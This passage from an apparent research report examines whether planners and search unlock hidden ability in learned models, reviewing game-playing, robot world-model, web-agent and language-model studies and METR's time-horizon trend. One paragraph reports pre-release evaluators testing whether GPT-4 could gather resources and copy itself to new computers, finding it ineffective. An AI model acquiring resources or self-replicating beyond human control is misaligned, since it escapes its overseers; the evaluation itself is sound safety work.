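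Jacob and colleagues directly compared a policy that imitated human players with and without search, using a version of the strategy board game Diplomacy where players move simultaneously and can't negotiate. Their search was a form of regret minimisation that penalises straying too far from the imitation policy. Adding it substantially improved play, and the policy still predicted human moves about as accurately. Existing regret-minimisation methods, which had no such penalty, predicted human moves poorly. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, adding a search tied to a human-like policy also greatly improved play.

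### The exchange rate between training and search

If search can substitute for training, the amount of training it replaces is a measure of the gain from planning. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex has simple rules, and researchers can make it harder by enlarging the board.

Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using self-play with search as in AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played them against each other in about 700 million games. He set the top of the scale of playing strength with an existing program that plays perfectly on these boards. He then took snapshots trained for the 9×9 board and varied their search from one position to 512.

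Ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much compute during play. If that rate held from a search of one position to a search of 512, the largest search would have the same effect as about 200 times as much training compute. For developers who quadrupled their training compute each year, turning on that search would match almost four years of growth in training compute. The rate applies only below perfect play, since more search can't improve a perfect player.

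This seems to make search much more efficient than training, since training can take months and a search takes seconds. Jones's explanation is that search only has to improve the answer for one position, while training has to improve the answers for every position the network may encounter. A developer who needs millions of decisions has to run a new search for each one, so at some point training takes less compute overall.

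Jones had wondered whether strength would spike as training compute or board size increased, which might have meant that a network had suddenly found some key insight, but it rose smoothly. On the steep part of the curve, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. Jones cautions that this smoothness might be peculiar to Hex, but Neumann and Gros found the same kind of steady growth in Connect Four and Pentago, another game of lining up pieces, until the programs approached perfect play. The slope in those games was much shallower, at about 220 points for a tenfold increase, so Jones's exchange rate may not carry over to other games.

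### Turning up the search in chess

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, report the effect of adding more search to a fixed chess network. They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter network of the kind used for language models on text records of games. It learned to judge moves and also learned the rules, including which moves are legal and how each one changes the board. It predicted the next position correctly 99.6% of the time, even for randomly generated boards that would never arise in normal play. The search could therefore use the network's own predictions instead of a separate rules program.

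The table gives ratings from the researchers' chess tournament, and the expected scores come from the Elo formula.

| Simulations per move | Rating | Gain over no search | Expected score against the version without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,367 | – | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1,435 | 68 | 0.60 |
| 250 | 1,542 | 175 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 1,592 | 225 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 1,633 | 266 | 0.82 |
| 2,000 | 1,707 | 340 | 0.88 |

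The first 100 simulations added only 68 points. Between 100 and 2,000 simulations, each doubling added about 63 points on average. The planner's code stayed the same throughout, and most of its benefit came from running it for longer.

Schultz and colleagues also trained the network to write out a small search as text before choosing its move. This moved the planning, on a small scale, from the scaffold into a single call to the model. The network played better when it wrote longer searches.

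### Where planning helped less

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested how search contributes to MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that learns its own model instead of receiving the rules. Their eight tasks included Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, control of simulated bodies and Go on a small board. They switched search on and off at different points and scored the results on a scale from 0% for an untrained agent to 100% for the full system.

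| Where the agent used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked one step ahead during training) | 46.7% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| To compute what the network should learn | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and again when tested | 100% |

Search during training accounted for most of the improvement. At test time, search helped a lot in only two tasks, Go and Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum). Giving the agents many more simulations than they had trained with did not raise the median score. Even with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model, the median gain was only about two percentage points.

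Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every move instead of following the network's preferences. Performance collapsed, even with the perfect simulator, because the network's value estimates were unreliable for moves it would rarely choose, and breadth-first search evaluated many of them. A planner with an accurate world model can therefore still fail if its value estimates are poor.

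This is evidence against a large gain from adding a planner at test time, but only for agents that have already learned from planning. None of the five variants was trained without deep search and then given it for the test, which is the case that matters for overhang.

Other researchers have reached high levels of play without search at play time. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter network on positions from 10 million human chess games. The network estimated the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program played the move with the highest estimate. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. Its rating against other programs was 2,299, but the two ratings are not comparable because they come from different pools of players.

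Search had already been used to produce the training labels. They came from Stockfish, the strongest chess engine of the time, which searches deeply and needed the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor to produce them. The network still did not play as well as Stockfish. The program also used Stockfish during play to finish games that it had all but won, because the network rated many winning moves equally and could switch between them without ever giving checkmate.

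Ruoss and colleagues ran other engines with and without search in the same tournament. AlphaZero scored 1,777 when it played its network's most probable move and 2,470 with 400 simulations, a gain of 693 points. The open-source program Leela Chess Zero went from 2,292 to 2,858, a gain of 566. When the engines instead used their networks' values to judge the position after each legal move, they scored 1,992 and 2,418 respectively. This one-step lookahead, about the simplest planner possible, produced between a fifth and a third of the gain from the full search.

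Two years later, the strongest network for playing chess without search had still learned from search. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) started from a Leela network trained to reproduce a tree search's visit counts and trained it further through games against itself, without search. Its accuracy on a set of 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, while its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. In 71% of the puzzles the original network failed, the correct move was its second choice. A small search should catch near misses like these, since it only has to look a little further along two promising moves.

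In some games search may not be needed even for training. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a program that played Stratego at the level of human experts without search. Players hide the identity of their pieces, and existing search methods could not handle the number of possible arrangements. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for an online strategy game using only wins and losses against itself. After seven days on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. This kind of training produces an agent directly, so no predictor becomes much more capable than the agent.

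### How large the gain was and how it arrived

With accurate rules, search added about 570 to 690 points to the two chess networks that Ruoss and colleagues tested at 400 simulations, and over 2,000 points to AlphaGo Zero's network at five seconds a move. Gains of this size took the same network from losing nearly every game to winning nearly every game. Schultz's network, which had learned to judge positions from Stockfish, gained only 68 points from 100 simulations, while the human-imitating networks gained several hundred from only 50. The comparison is rough because the games, opponents and ways of choosing moves differed, but it fits the idea that search adds most to a network that has learned the least planning.

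The gain grew with the search budget, and no experiment found a threshold at which play suddenly improved. The gain is therefore gradual as computation increases, but not necessarily over time. Once the search code exists, going from 100 simulations to 2,000 means changing one number, and anyone with enough hardware can do it the same day. The computation needed to run the search limits the jump. Schultz and colleagues note that their searching agents were too slow for the fast games on which their rating scale was based.

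Chess could not build up the kind of overhang that the claim about world models describes, because programmers had the rules and a way to search from the start. Alan Turing was already exploring how a machine might search for moves in the 1950s. Programs lacked good judgement of positions, and as networks improved, existing planners could always use them.

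## Experiments with robots and simulated worlds: adding a planner to a learned model

A robot's planner usually has to rely on a learned model, because nobody can write down exact rules for how a cup tips or a rope folds, as programmers can for chess and Go. The internet holds millions of hours of video of people handling things, but records that pair video with a robot's commands are scarce. Researchers have therefore started training a predictor on the plentiful video and then adding a planner or a policy using much less data. These experiments are the closest laboratory version of the overhang claim, although the tasks are mostly short and simple.

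### Model-predictive control with a video model

In June 2025, Meta released V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). The model learned by predicting hidden parts of each video. It predicts a representation, a set of numbers that summarises each part of the picture, rather than pixels. It can therefore ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

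V-JEPA 2 takes no actions as input, so it can't predict what would happen if a robot moved its arm. To add that ability, the researchers froze the billion-parameter model and trained a second network of 300 million parameters on top of it, using under 62 hours of recordings of people operating a robot arm. That is one hour for every 16,000 hours of video used to train V-JEPA 2. The recordings included failures and weren't labeled by task or success. The combined system, V-JEPA 2-AC, is an action-conditioned world model.

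The planner on top needed no training. It uses model-predictive control, an old engineering method in which a controller plans, carries out only the beginning of the plan, and then plans again from what it observes. A person gives the robot a picture of the desired result, and the loop runs as follows:

1. Convert the current camera image and the goal picture into representations.
2. Draw 800 random candidate actions. Each is a set of seven numbers that describe how the robot's hand moves and turns and how its gripper opens or closes.
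3. Use the model to predict the representation that would follow each action.
4. Score each action by how close its predicted result is to the goal.
5. Keep the best candidates, draw 800 more that resemble them, and repeat for ten rounds.
6. Carry out the winning action, take a new picture and start again.

With a longer horizon, each candidate would be a sequence of actions, and the robot would still carry out only the first action before planning again.

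Planning again after every action compensates for errors in a model that is roughly right. In one test, the correct move was 10 centimetres to one side, but the model rated a move of about 5 centimetres best. A robot that makes the shorter move can then see that it hasn't arrived and move further.

### What the robot arm could do

The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy that imitates recorded behaviour. Octo had already trained on more than a million robot trajectories, and the researchers trained it further on the full dataset from which V-JEPA 2-AC's 62 hours of recordings came. Each figure is the average of ten trials in each laboratory.

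| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC with planner | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

With so few trials, two extra successes move a success rate by ten points, but the largest differences are too big to be luck. They compare V-JEPA 2-AC with a different system, so they don't strictly measure the gain from planning. V-JEPA 2-AC without its planner can't serve as the baseline, because it gives the robot no commands.

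The planner looked only one action ahead. It chose the move that would immediately make the scene look most like the goal picture, which doesn't work if the robot must first reach for a cup somewhere else. The short-sighted agent in the pump example had the same weakness. Assran's team got round this by doing the long-range planning themselves. For each pick-and-place task, they gave the robot three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The robot worked towards each picture for a fixed number of steps.

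The researchers say longer plans are difficult for the usual reasons, which are that errors accumulate and the search grows exponentially. They also limited each move to about 13 centimetres because the training data contained few larger ones, and they tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

The same study includes a small test of whether an existing predictor had unused ability. Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, had been trained on 20 million hours of video, and its developers had mentioned planning as a future use. As far as Assran's team knew, nobody had yet used it to control a robot. The team trained it further on the robot recordings and added the same kind of planner. In one laboratory, it succeeded in 80% of attempts to reach a position but never picked up and placed an object.

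Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, even though it considered only a tenth as many candidates. A full pick-and-place attempt with Cosmos took over an hour. More planning time might have improved its results, and Cosmos's developers might have adapted it better. Still, although Cosmos was trained on far more video, it was much less useful to this planner, partly because generating video to compare actions is slow.

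### One model with several planners

In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) used several planners with the same model, which shows more clearly how much depends on the planner. They kept DINOv2, an image model trained on general pictures, frozen and trained a network of about 19 million parameters on top of it to predict how an action changes the representation of a scene. They trained a separate network for each simulated environment, using recordings without rewards.

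The tasks included moving a ball through a maze, getting through a door in a wall, and pushing a T-shaped block into a given position (Push-T). The table gives the success rates of three planners. The "Search" planner draws candidate plans and refines the best ones, as V-JEPA 2-AC's planner does.

| Planner | Maze | Push-T | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, plan once | 0.22 | 0.28 | – |
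| Search, plan once | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Search, plan again as results come in | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Gradient descent starts with one plan and repeatedly adjusts it in whichever direction the model predicts will help. The model was the same in every row, so the differences between rows are direct evidence that a better planner can get much more out of it. Someone who had tried only gradient descent might have concluded that the model knew little about mazes. Search with replanning needed no further training, but planning one action sequence took 53 seconds on a single graphics processor.

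Adding a planner did not make the model reliable outside its training data. A version trained on blocks of four shapes succeeded in only 34% of attempts with two new shapes, though that was almost twice the rate of the best alternative. The Push-T result also relied on good data. Its 18,500 recordings were replays of expert runs with added noise, so the model had seen plenty of competent pushing. In most of the other environments, recordings of random actions were enough.

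### When better prediction produces better plans

Zhou and colleagues also varied the amount of training data for Push-T. They measured how closely the predicted images matched the actual ones, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Recordings in training | Image similarity | Success with planner |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.949 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.973 | 0.48 |
| 5,000 | 0.981 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.984 | 0.88 |
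| 18,500 | 0.987 | 0.92 |

Image similarity rose only from 0.949 to 0.987 while the success rate rose more than tenfold, so an observer who followed only image similarity would see slow progress. The contrast is partly an effect of the scale, because the distance from a perfect similarity score shrank by almost three-quarters. The success rate also rose steadily with more data rather than jumping from failure to success.

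The wall task is an example of objective mismatch, because models with nearly the same image score differed widely in how often they succeeded. The researchers kept the same planner and changed the image model. A version built on ResNet, an older image model, reached a similarity of 0.996 and got through the door 12% of the time. Another, which used a single summary of each picture from DINOv2, also scored 0.996 but succeeded 58% of the time. The full version scored 0.997 and succeeded 96% of the time. Most of each picture is an unchanging background, so placing the moving dot slightly wrong probably has little effect on the score, but it can send the plan into the wall.

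### Training a policy inside the model

Planning can also be done in advance. A policy practises in situations that the world model simulates, then acts without searching. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) did this in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* with Dreamer 4, an agent for the video game Minecraft. They used 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid players and never let the agent practise in the real game.

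They built the agent in three phases:

1. Train a two-billion-parameter model to predict the next video frames from past frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
2. Train it further to imitate the players' actions for a given task, and to predict when a task has succeeded.
3. Freeze most of the model and improve only two small networks on top, the policy and an estimate of future reward, by reinforcement learning on imagined play.

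The goal was to obtain a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. The table gives the share of 1,000 hour-long games in which each agent reached each milestone. The first agent imitated players without having learned a world model. The second had gone through phases 1 and 2, and the third had also practised in imagination.

| Milestone | Imitation only | World model, then imitation | Practice in imagination added |
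|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 4.3% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The second and third agents used the same large network, so the gain from one to the other, which was useful but moderate, came almost entirely from planning. Making an iron pickaxe takes 23 subgoals. If these were equally hard and independent, the rise in success rate from 16.9% to 29.0% would mean that the failure rate per subgoal fell from about 7.4% to 5.2%. Learning to predict the game before imitating players helped more than practising in imagination, so much of what the predictor had learned had already reached the agent through imitation, before any planning.

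Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in seven games in a thousand, and was the first agent to do so from recorded data alone. Earlier agents had obtained diamonds by practising in the game, so the learned model had not put Dreamer 4 ahead of the best agents. Dreamer 4 also had help with long-term planning from the researchers, who wrote a fixed list of 25 subgoals for it to work through, from collecting logs to mining the diamond. The model's memory covered only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and it was sometimes wrong about what the player was carrying.

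Several parts of the method help prevent the policy from exploiting mistakes in the model. A penalty keeps the policy close to the players' behaviour, much like the one Jacob and colleagues added to their search in Diplomacy. Hafner and colleagues also trained the model's predictions on ordinary play rather than on the successful clips used for imitation, because a model trained only on successes would predict success too often. These precautions make the policy more reliable but probably also keep it away from strategies that no recorded player used.

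Another result suggests that adding actions to a video predictor takes little data. The researchers trained the model on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied the matching actions for only 100 of them. On two measures of image quality, this produced 85% and 100% of the improvement that came from supplying all the actions. The model also learned to predict the effects of actions in parts of the game where it had seen only video without actions.

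### Video models that produce actions themselves

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview with later additions, compares Dreamer 4 to language model training, but notes that in a language model the predictor and the policy are the same network. Some robot systems from 2026 also merge the two. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter system built on a video generator. Given an instruction and the current view, it generates the next video frames and the robot's actions together. *Action Images* (2026) turns the robot's commands into images so that a video generator can act as the policy without a separate action module. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) cites LingBot-VA, another system that predicts video and actions together.

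These systems generate a future and the actions that go with it without searching through many possible plans, so any planning they do is learned in training. In DreamZero, larger pretrained video models predicted better video, which led directly to better actions. If that pattern holds, robots benefit from progress in video prediction each time someone converts a new video model to control them, and a pause in conversions would let an overhang build up.

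*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* also reports that DreamZero adapted to a new robot with only 30 minutes of "play data", or recordings of the robot acting without a set task. But the model had already learned to control a different robot, so the result doesn't show how much data it would take to turn a passive predictor into an agent.

### A language model that simulates websites

On real websites, a planner can't explore by trial and error, because it can't undo a purchase. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a language model as the simulator. Their scaffold, WebDreamer, prompts the model to suggest several actions and discard the irrelevant ones. For each remaining action, the model describes how the page would change, then scores that predicted result by whether the task would be complete, on track or going wrong. The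 scaffold averages several scores for each action, carries out the action with the highest average and repeats the process. The robot arm's planner uses the same loop, but with numerical representations instead of sentences.

The baseline agent used the same language model as WebDreamer, GPT-4o, but chose each action directly. WebDreamer raised success from 17.6% to 23.6% on VisualWebArena, a set of 233 tasks on copies of real websites, and from 26% to 37% on 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, which uses live sites. On the 104 tasks of Mind2Web-Live, success rose from 20.2% to 25.0%, or about five more tasks. WebDreamer took two to three times as long as the baseline on VisualWebArena. A tree search that carried out actions and then reset the site reached 26.2% on the same benchmark, but it took about ten times as long as the baseline and can't run on live websites.

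The researchers checked that the simulation itself was responsible for the improvement. When the language model scored the suggested actions without predicting their results, it performed only slightly better than the baseline. The improvement also depended on the simulator's quality. With a small model, Qwen2-VL-7B, as the simulator, the success rate on VisualWebArena was 17.2%, no better than without a planner. After the team trained that model on 3.1 million automatically collected examples of web pages changing, the rate rose to 21.9%.

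WebDreamer did best when it planned one step ahead, and it lost much of its advantage when it planned two or three. The language model tended to invent helpful next actions, such as clicking a button that wasn't on the page it had predicted. Every plan then appeared to be going well, so the scores no longer separated good first actions from bad ones. These are the false treasures described earlier, and longer plans gave the model more chances to produce them.

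### Agents with a simulator they could not use

WebDreamer uses ordinary code to make the language model compare alternatives. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had to manage their own simulations. They gave nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families a simulator to use before acting. The tasks were two grid puzzles, navigation through a building and control of a robot arm. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so errors in the world model could not explain a failure.

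Average success fell by four to eight percentage points in six of the nine models and did not change in one. GPT-5 improved by one point and GPT-5-mini by two. GPT-5 used the simulator in only 21% of the tasks, while Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly all and had the largest decline. Results were even worse when the researchers required the agents to simulate before acting.

Qian and colleagues found problems at every stage of using the simulator. The agents often didn't recognise when a simulation would help, or asked for one that couldn't settle their question. They misread results, or ignored them because they were confident in their first idea. Many simulated again and again without making progress. The researchers suggest that agents should propose several possibilities, simulate each one and compare the results. They also suggest that reinforcement learning could teach agents when a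 simulation is worth running.

In the paper's procedure, each simulation also starts from the real current situation. An agent therefore can't simulate a second action from the result of the first, so it can't search far ahead unless one action contains several moves. A simple search program that could use the exact copy without this limit should be able to solve a small grid puzzle. The experiment therefore shows that access to a good world model is not the same as having a planner, but it doesn't show that a planner would fail. The study also left out Claude and Gemini models because of cost, and the newest model it tested was GPT-5, from 2025, so later models may do better.

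### Cost, gain and reach

| Study | What it added | Gain | Longest horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assran and colleagues | A network trained on under 62 hours of robot data, plus a loop taking 16 seconds per action | 80% against 15% for an imitation policy (placing a cup) | One action per plan, 18 actions per task with three goal pictures |
| Zhou and colleagues | A search with no training, taking 53 seconds per plan | 0.98 against 0.22 with a poor planner (maze) | Push-T goals within 25 steps |
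| Hafner and colleagues | Two small networks, trained on imagined play | 16.9% to 29.0% (iron pickaxe) | One-hour games with 25 set subgoals |
| Gu and colleagues | A scaffold that makes tasks take two to three times as long | 26% to 37% (Online-Mind2Web) | One step per plan worked best |
| Qian and colleagues | Optional access to an exact simulator | Between −8 and +2 percentage points | One action per simulation |

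The experiments support the premise that planners need little code and training data. The planning loops are standard methods, and the robot arm needed a tiny amount of data compared with the video. But a robot that plans for 16 seconds before each movement is too slow for most jobs. Faster hardware and better search would shorten the wait.

People also turned the goal into a form the planner could use, as a photograph, a list of subgoals or labelled successes, and the table doesn't count that work. It takes a minute when the goal is a cup on a table, but it may be most of the work when the goal is a satisfied customer. Language models can describe goals in words, but WebDreamer had trouble scoring imagined pages, which suggests that a description alone doesn't give a planner reliable feedback.

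The evidence that planners can get much more ability out of a learned model is weaker. Planners took some models from near failure to reliable success on tasks of a few steps, and a poor planner left most of that ability unused. Yet the two planners that worked outside simulation, on the robot arm and on live websites, planned only one step ahead, which is consistent with the mathematical error bounds. This leaves open whether more accurate models would support long plans, because the best planner for a model from 2024 or 2025 may be a poor guide to the best planner for its successor.

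Short tasks are also a poor guide to long jobs. Failures compound, as with the contractor's pumps, so an arm that places a cup 80% of the time would place ten in a row only about once in nine attempts. That figure also leaves out recovery from mistakes, such as noticing a dropped cup and picking it up again. Long jobs depend heavily on recovery, and an experiment that ends after one cup can't measure it.

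None of the experiments followed planners and models over several years, so they can't show whether capability jumped relative to an earlier trend. They do hint at how long a predictor goes unused before someone builds an agent from it. The video generator that DreamZero is built on appeared in 2025, and researchers had made a robot policy from it by February 2026. Where such conversions are normal research projects, the lag between a new video model and the agents built on it may be little more than a year.

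## Language models since 2023: how a text predictor became an agent

Language models provide the multi-year record that the robot experiments lack. Developers first train them to predict text, then turn them into agents that can carry out a job. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the techniques used in the second step as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor. The record has a serious weakness as evidence about overhang because predictors kept improving while people were learning to build agents from them. An agent may therefore have improved because of a better predictor, a better planner or both.

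### A planning loop around GPT-4

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, evaluators at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. They wanted to know whether it could gather resources and copy itself to new computers without human help. OpenAI's system card reports that the model was ineffective at this in preliminary tests.

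AutoGPT, a free program by the developer Toran Bruce Richards, appeared about two weeks after GPT-4. A user typed in some goals, and the program repeated a short cycle:

1. Send GPT-4 the goals, a list of permitted commands and a record of recent steps.
2. Receive a reply containing a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command, such as a web search.
3. Run the command.
4. Store the result and start again.

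AutoGPT prompted GPT-4 for the next action and carried it out. This made it a weaker planner than the pump loop, which compared nine plans and picked the best.

AutoGPT became one of the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks, but it rarely finished long tasks. It repeated steps, lost track of the goal and treated invented facts as results. Mialon and colleagues measured the problem in *GAIA*, a benchmark from November 2023 whose questions require web searches and other tools. People answered 92% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 answered 15% when a person chose its tools for each question. AutoGPT running on GPT-4 scored lower.

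The loop had two problems. The standard version of GPT-4 could read only about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, so the record of a long job soon became too long for it to read in full. OpenAI had also trained it to answer people, which gave it little practice at noticing and fixing its own mistakes over many steps. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) later noted that agents in general often struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for any single step.

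Adding a planner to GPT-4 was therefore as easy as the overhang claim supposes, and people did it almost immediately, but the planner added little to what the model could do.

### What cheap improvements were worth in 2023

Other additions did better on narrower tasks. Davidson, Denain and colleagues catalogued them in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a paper from December 2023. They called them post-training enhancements and sorted them into five types:

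- tool use, such as teaching a model to use a web browser
- prompting methods, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning
- scaffolding
- solution selection, which means generating many answers and choosing the best
- data generation, in which a model produces examples for its own further training.

To compare techniques tested on different tasks, they estimated each one's compute-equivalent gain, or how many times as much computation the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. If a technique raises a score from 40% to 50%, and a model trained with five times the computation would also score 50%, the technique has a compute-equivalent gain of five.

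Most of the surveyed enhancements improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. If developers quadruple their training computation every year, a fivefold gain equals a little over one year of growth and a twentyfold gain a little over two.

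These are large gains for the money, and they suggest that models in 2023 had a good deal of unused ability on particular benchmarks. But Davidson and colleagues took their figures from published results instead of running their own experiments, and researchers tend to test a technique on tasks that suit it. The gains may also overlap, so combining three enhancements would not necessarily triple the benefit. Most of the benchmarks involved single questions, and experience with AutoGPT suggests that much less of the gain carried over to long jobs.

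### Reinforcement learning on written reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI reported that, with one attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74% of the AIME, a difficult American high school mathematics exam, while its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%.

OpenAI published little about the method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar one in January 2025 in its paper *DeepSeek-R1*. The simplest version started from a base model that had learned only to predict text:

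1. Give the model a problem whose answer a program can check.
2. Let it write several attempts.
3. Reward the attempts that end in the right answer and follow the required format.
4. Adjust the model to make such attempts more likely, and repeat.

The model's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions to copy. During training, its attempts grew longer, and it checked its own work and tried other approaches more often. DeepSeek later said the reasoning training cost about $294,000, compared with roughly $5.6 million for the final training run of the base model.

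This is the clearest case of a language model having a lot of unused ability that inexpensive training could bring out. It isn't strictly a planning gain, because training changed the model. But the only new information the model received was whether its answers were right, so most of the mathematics must have come from the base model.

Written reasoning matters because a model can do only a little planning without it. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tests models on a star-shaped network, with several equally long branches leading from the centre. The model sees a list of the links and the name of the point at the end of one branch, and must say which first step from the centre leads there. It has to trace the whole branch back to the centre, because nothing near the centre distinguishes the branches. The researchers allowed no written reasoning and told the models only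 whether the final answer was right.

| Model | Most steps it learned to plan |
|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch (1.6 million parameters) | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, after fine-tuning | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, shown examples but not fine-tuned | 7 |
| Fine-tuned models allowed to write out their steps | 20, the most tested |

In the first three rows, a model passed if it did reliably better than guessing, which is a low bar. An enormous increase in size added only a few steps.

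The models' main difficulty was finding the method. Models trained directly on six-step problems never did better than guessing, but models trained on five-step problems could then solve some with eight. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small networks learned to plan at least 15 steps in one pass, because their training mixed short problems with long ones. When the researchers taught the models to write the steps out, 20 rounds of training updates were enough for the longest problems. So a model can fail to learn a skill with one kind of training and learn it easily with another, which makes it hard to know in advance how much a model could do.

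Newer models still depend on written reasoning. According to the forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does poorly on chess puzzles and sudoku when it can't write out its reasoning first.

### Measuring agents by the length of the job

From 2025, developers also used reinforcement learning to train models on whole jobs, in which a model edits files, runs programs and responds to errors. The best long record of the results is *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a non-profit that grew out of the team that had tested GPT-4 in a loop. It tracks how long a task can be before an agent becomes unreliable at it. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks, has agents try the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a task takes people.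 An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. An agent with a one-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for an hour, and it fails some tasks that take people ten minutes.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
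| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's January 2026 post *Time Horizon 1.1*. In March 2026, METR published a correction that lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, so the figure for Opus 4.5 may be closer to four and a half hours. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026. METR says on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the set of tasks contained too few long ones.

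METR replaced that set in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new results for public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) passes on a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 would have grown to about 50 hours by September, so a working week is close to the trend.

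### A steeper slope

METR first estimated, in March 2025, that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By January 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Later estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute, which used METR's 80% horizon, and from Anthropic were about four months. Progress therefore became roughly twice as fast around 2024.

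From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled nearly eight times in just under three years. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, that would have taken about four and a half years. So agents got about a year and a half ahead of the old trend, with the gain spread over many releases.

Reinforcement learning on reasoning did not cause a sudden jump in the series either. In METR's original measurements, GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about nine minutes, and the full version of o1, from December, had about 39. But an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October without extended reasoning, already reached about 28. Performance on long software tasks kept improving quickly that autumn, without the jump seen in mathematics scores.

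Part of the rapid growth in AI time horizons may be due to how they are measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time people need. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take thirty. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Much of the growth after GPT-4 was within this easier range. The same effect can't explain the later growth from one hour to many hours.

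METR's trend is more trustworthy than its individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. This possible bias remains untested and could change the doubling time as well.

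### Shorter horizons on real work

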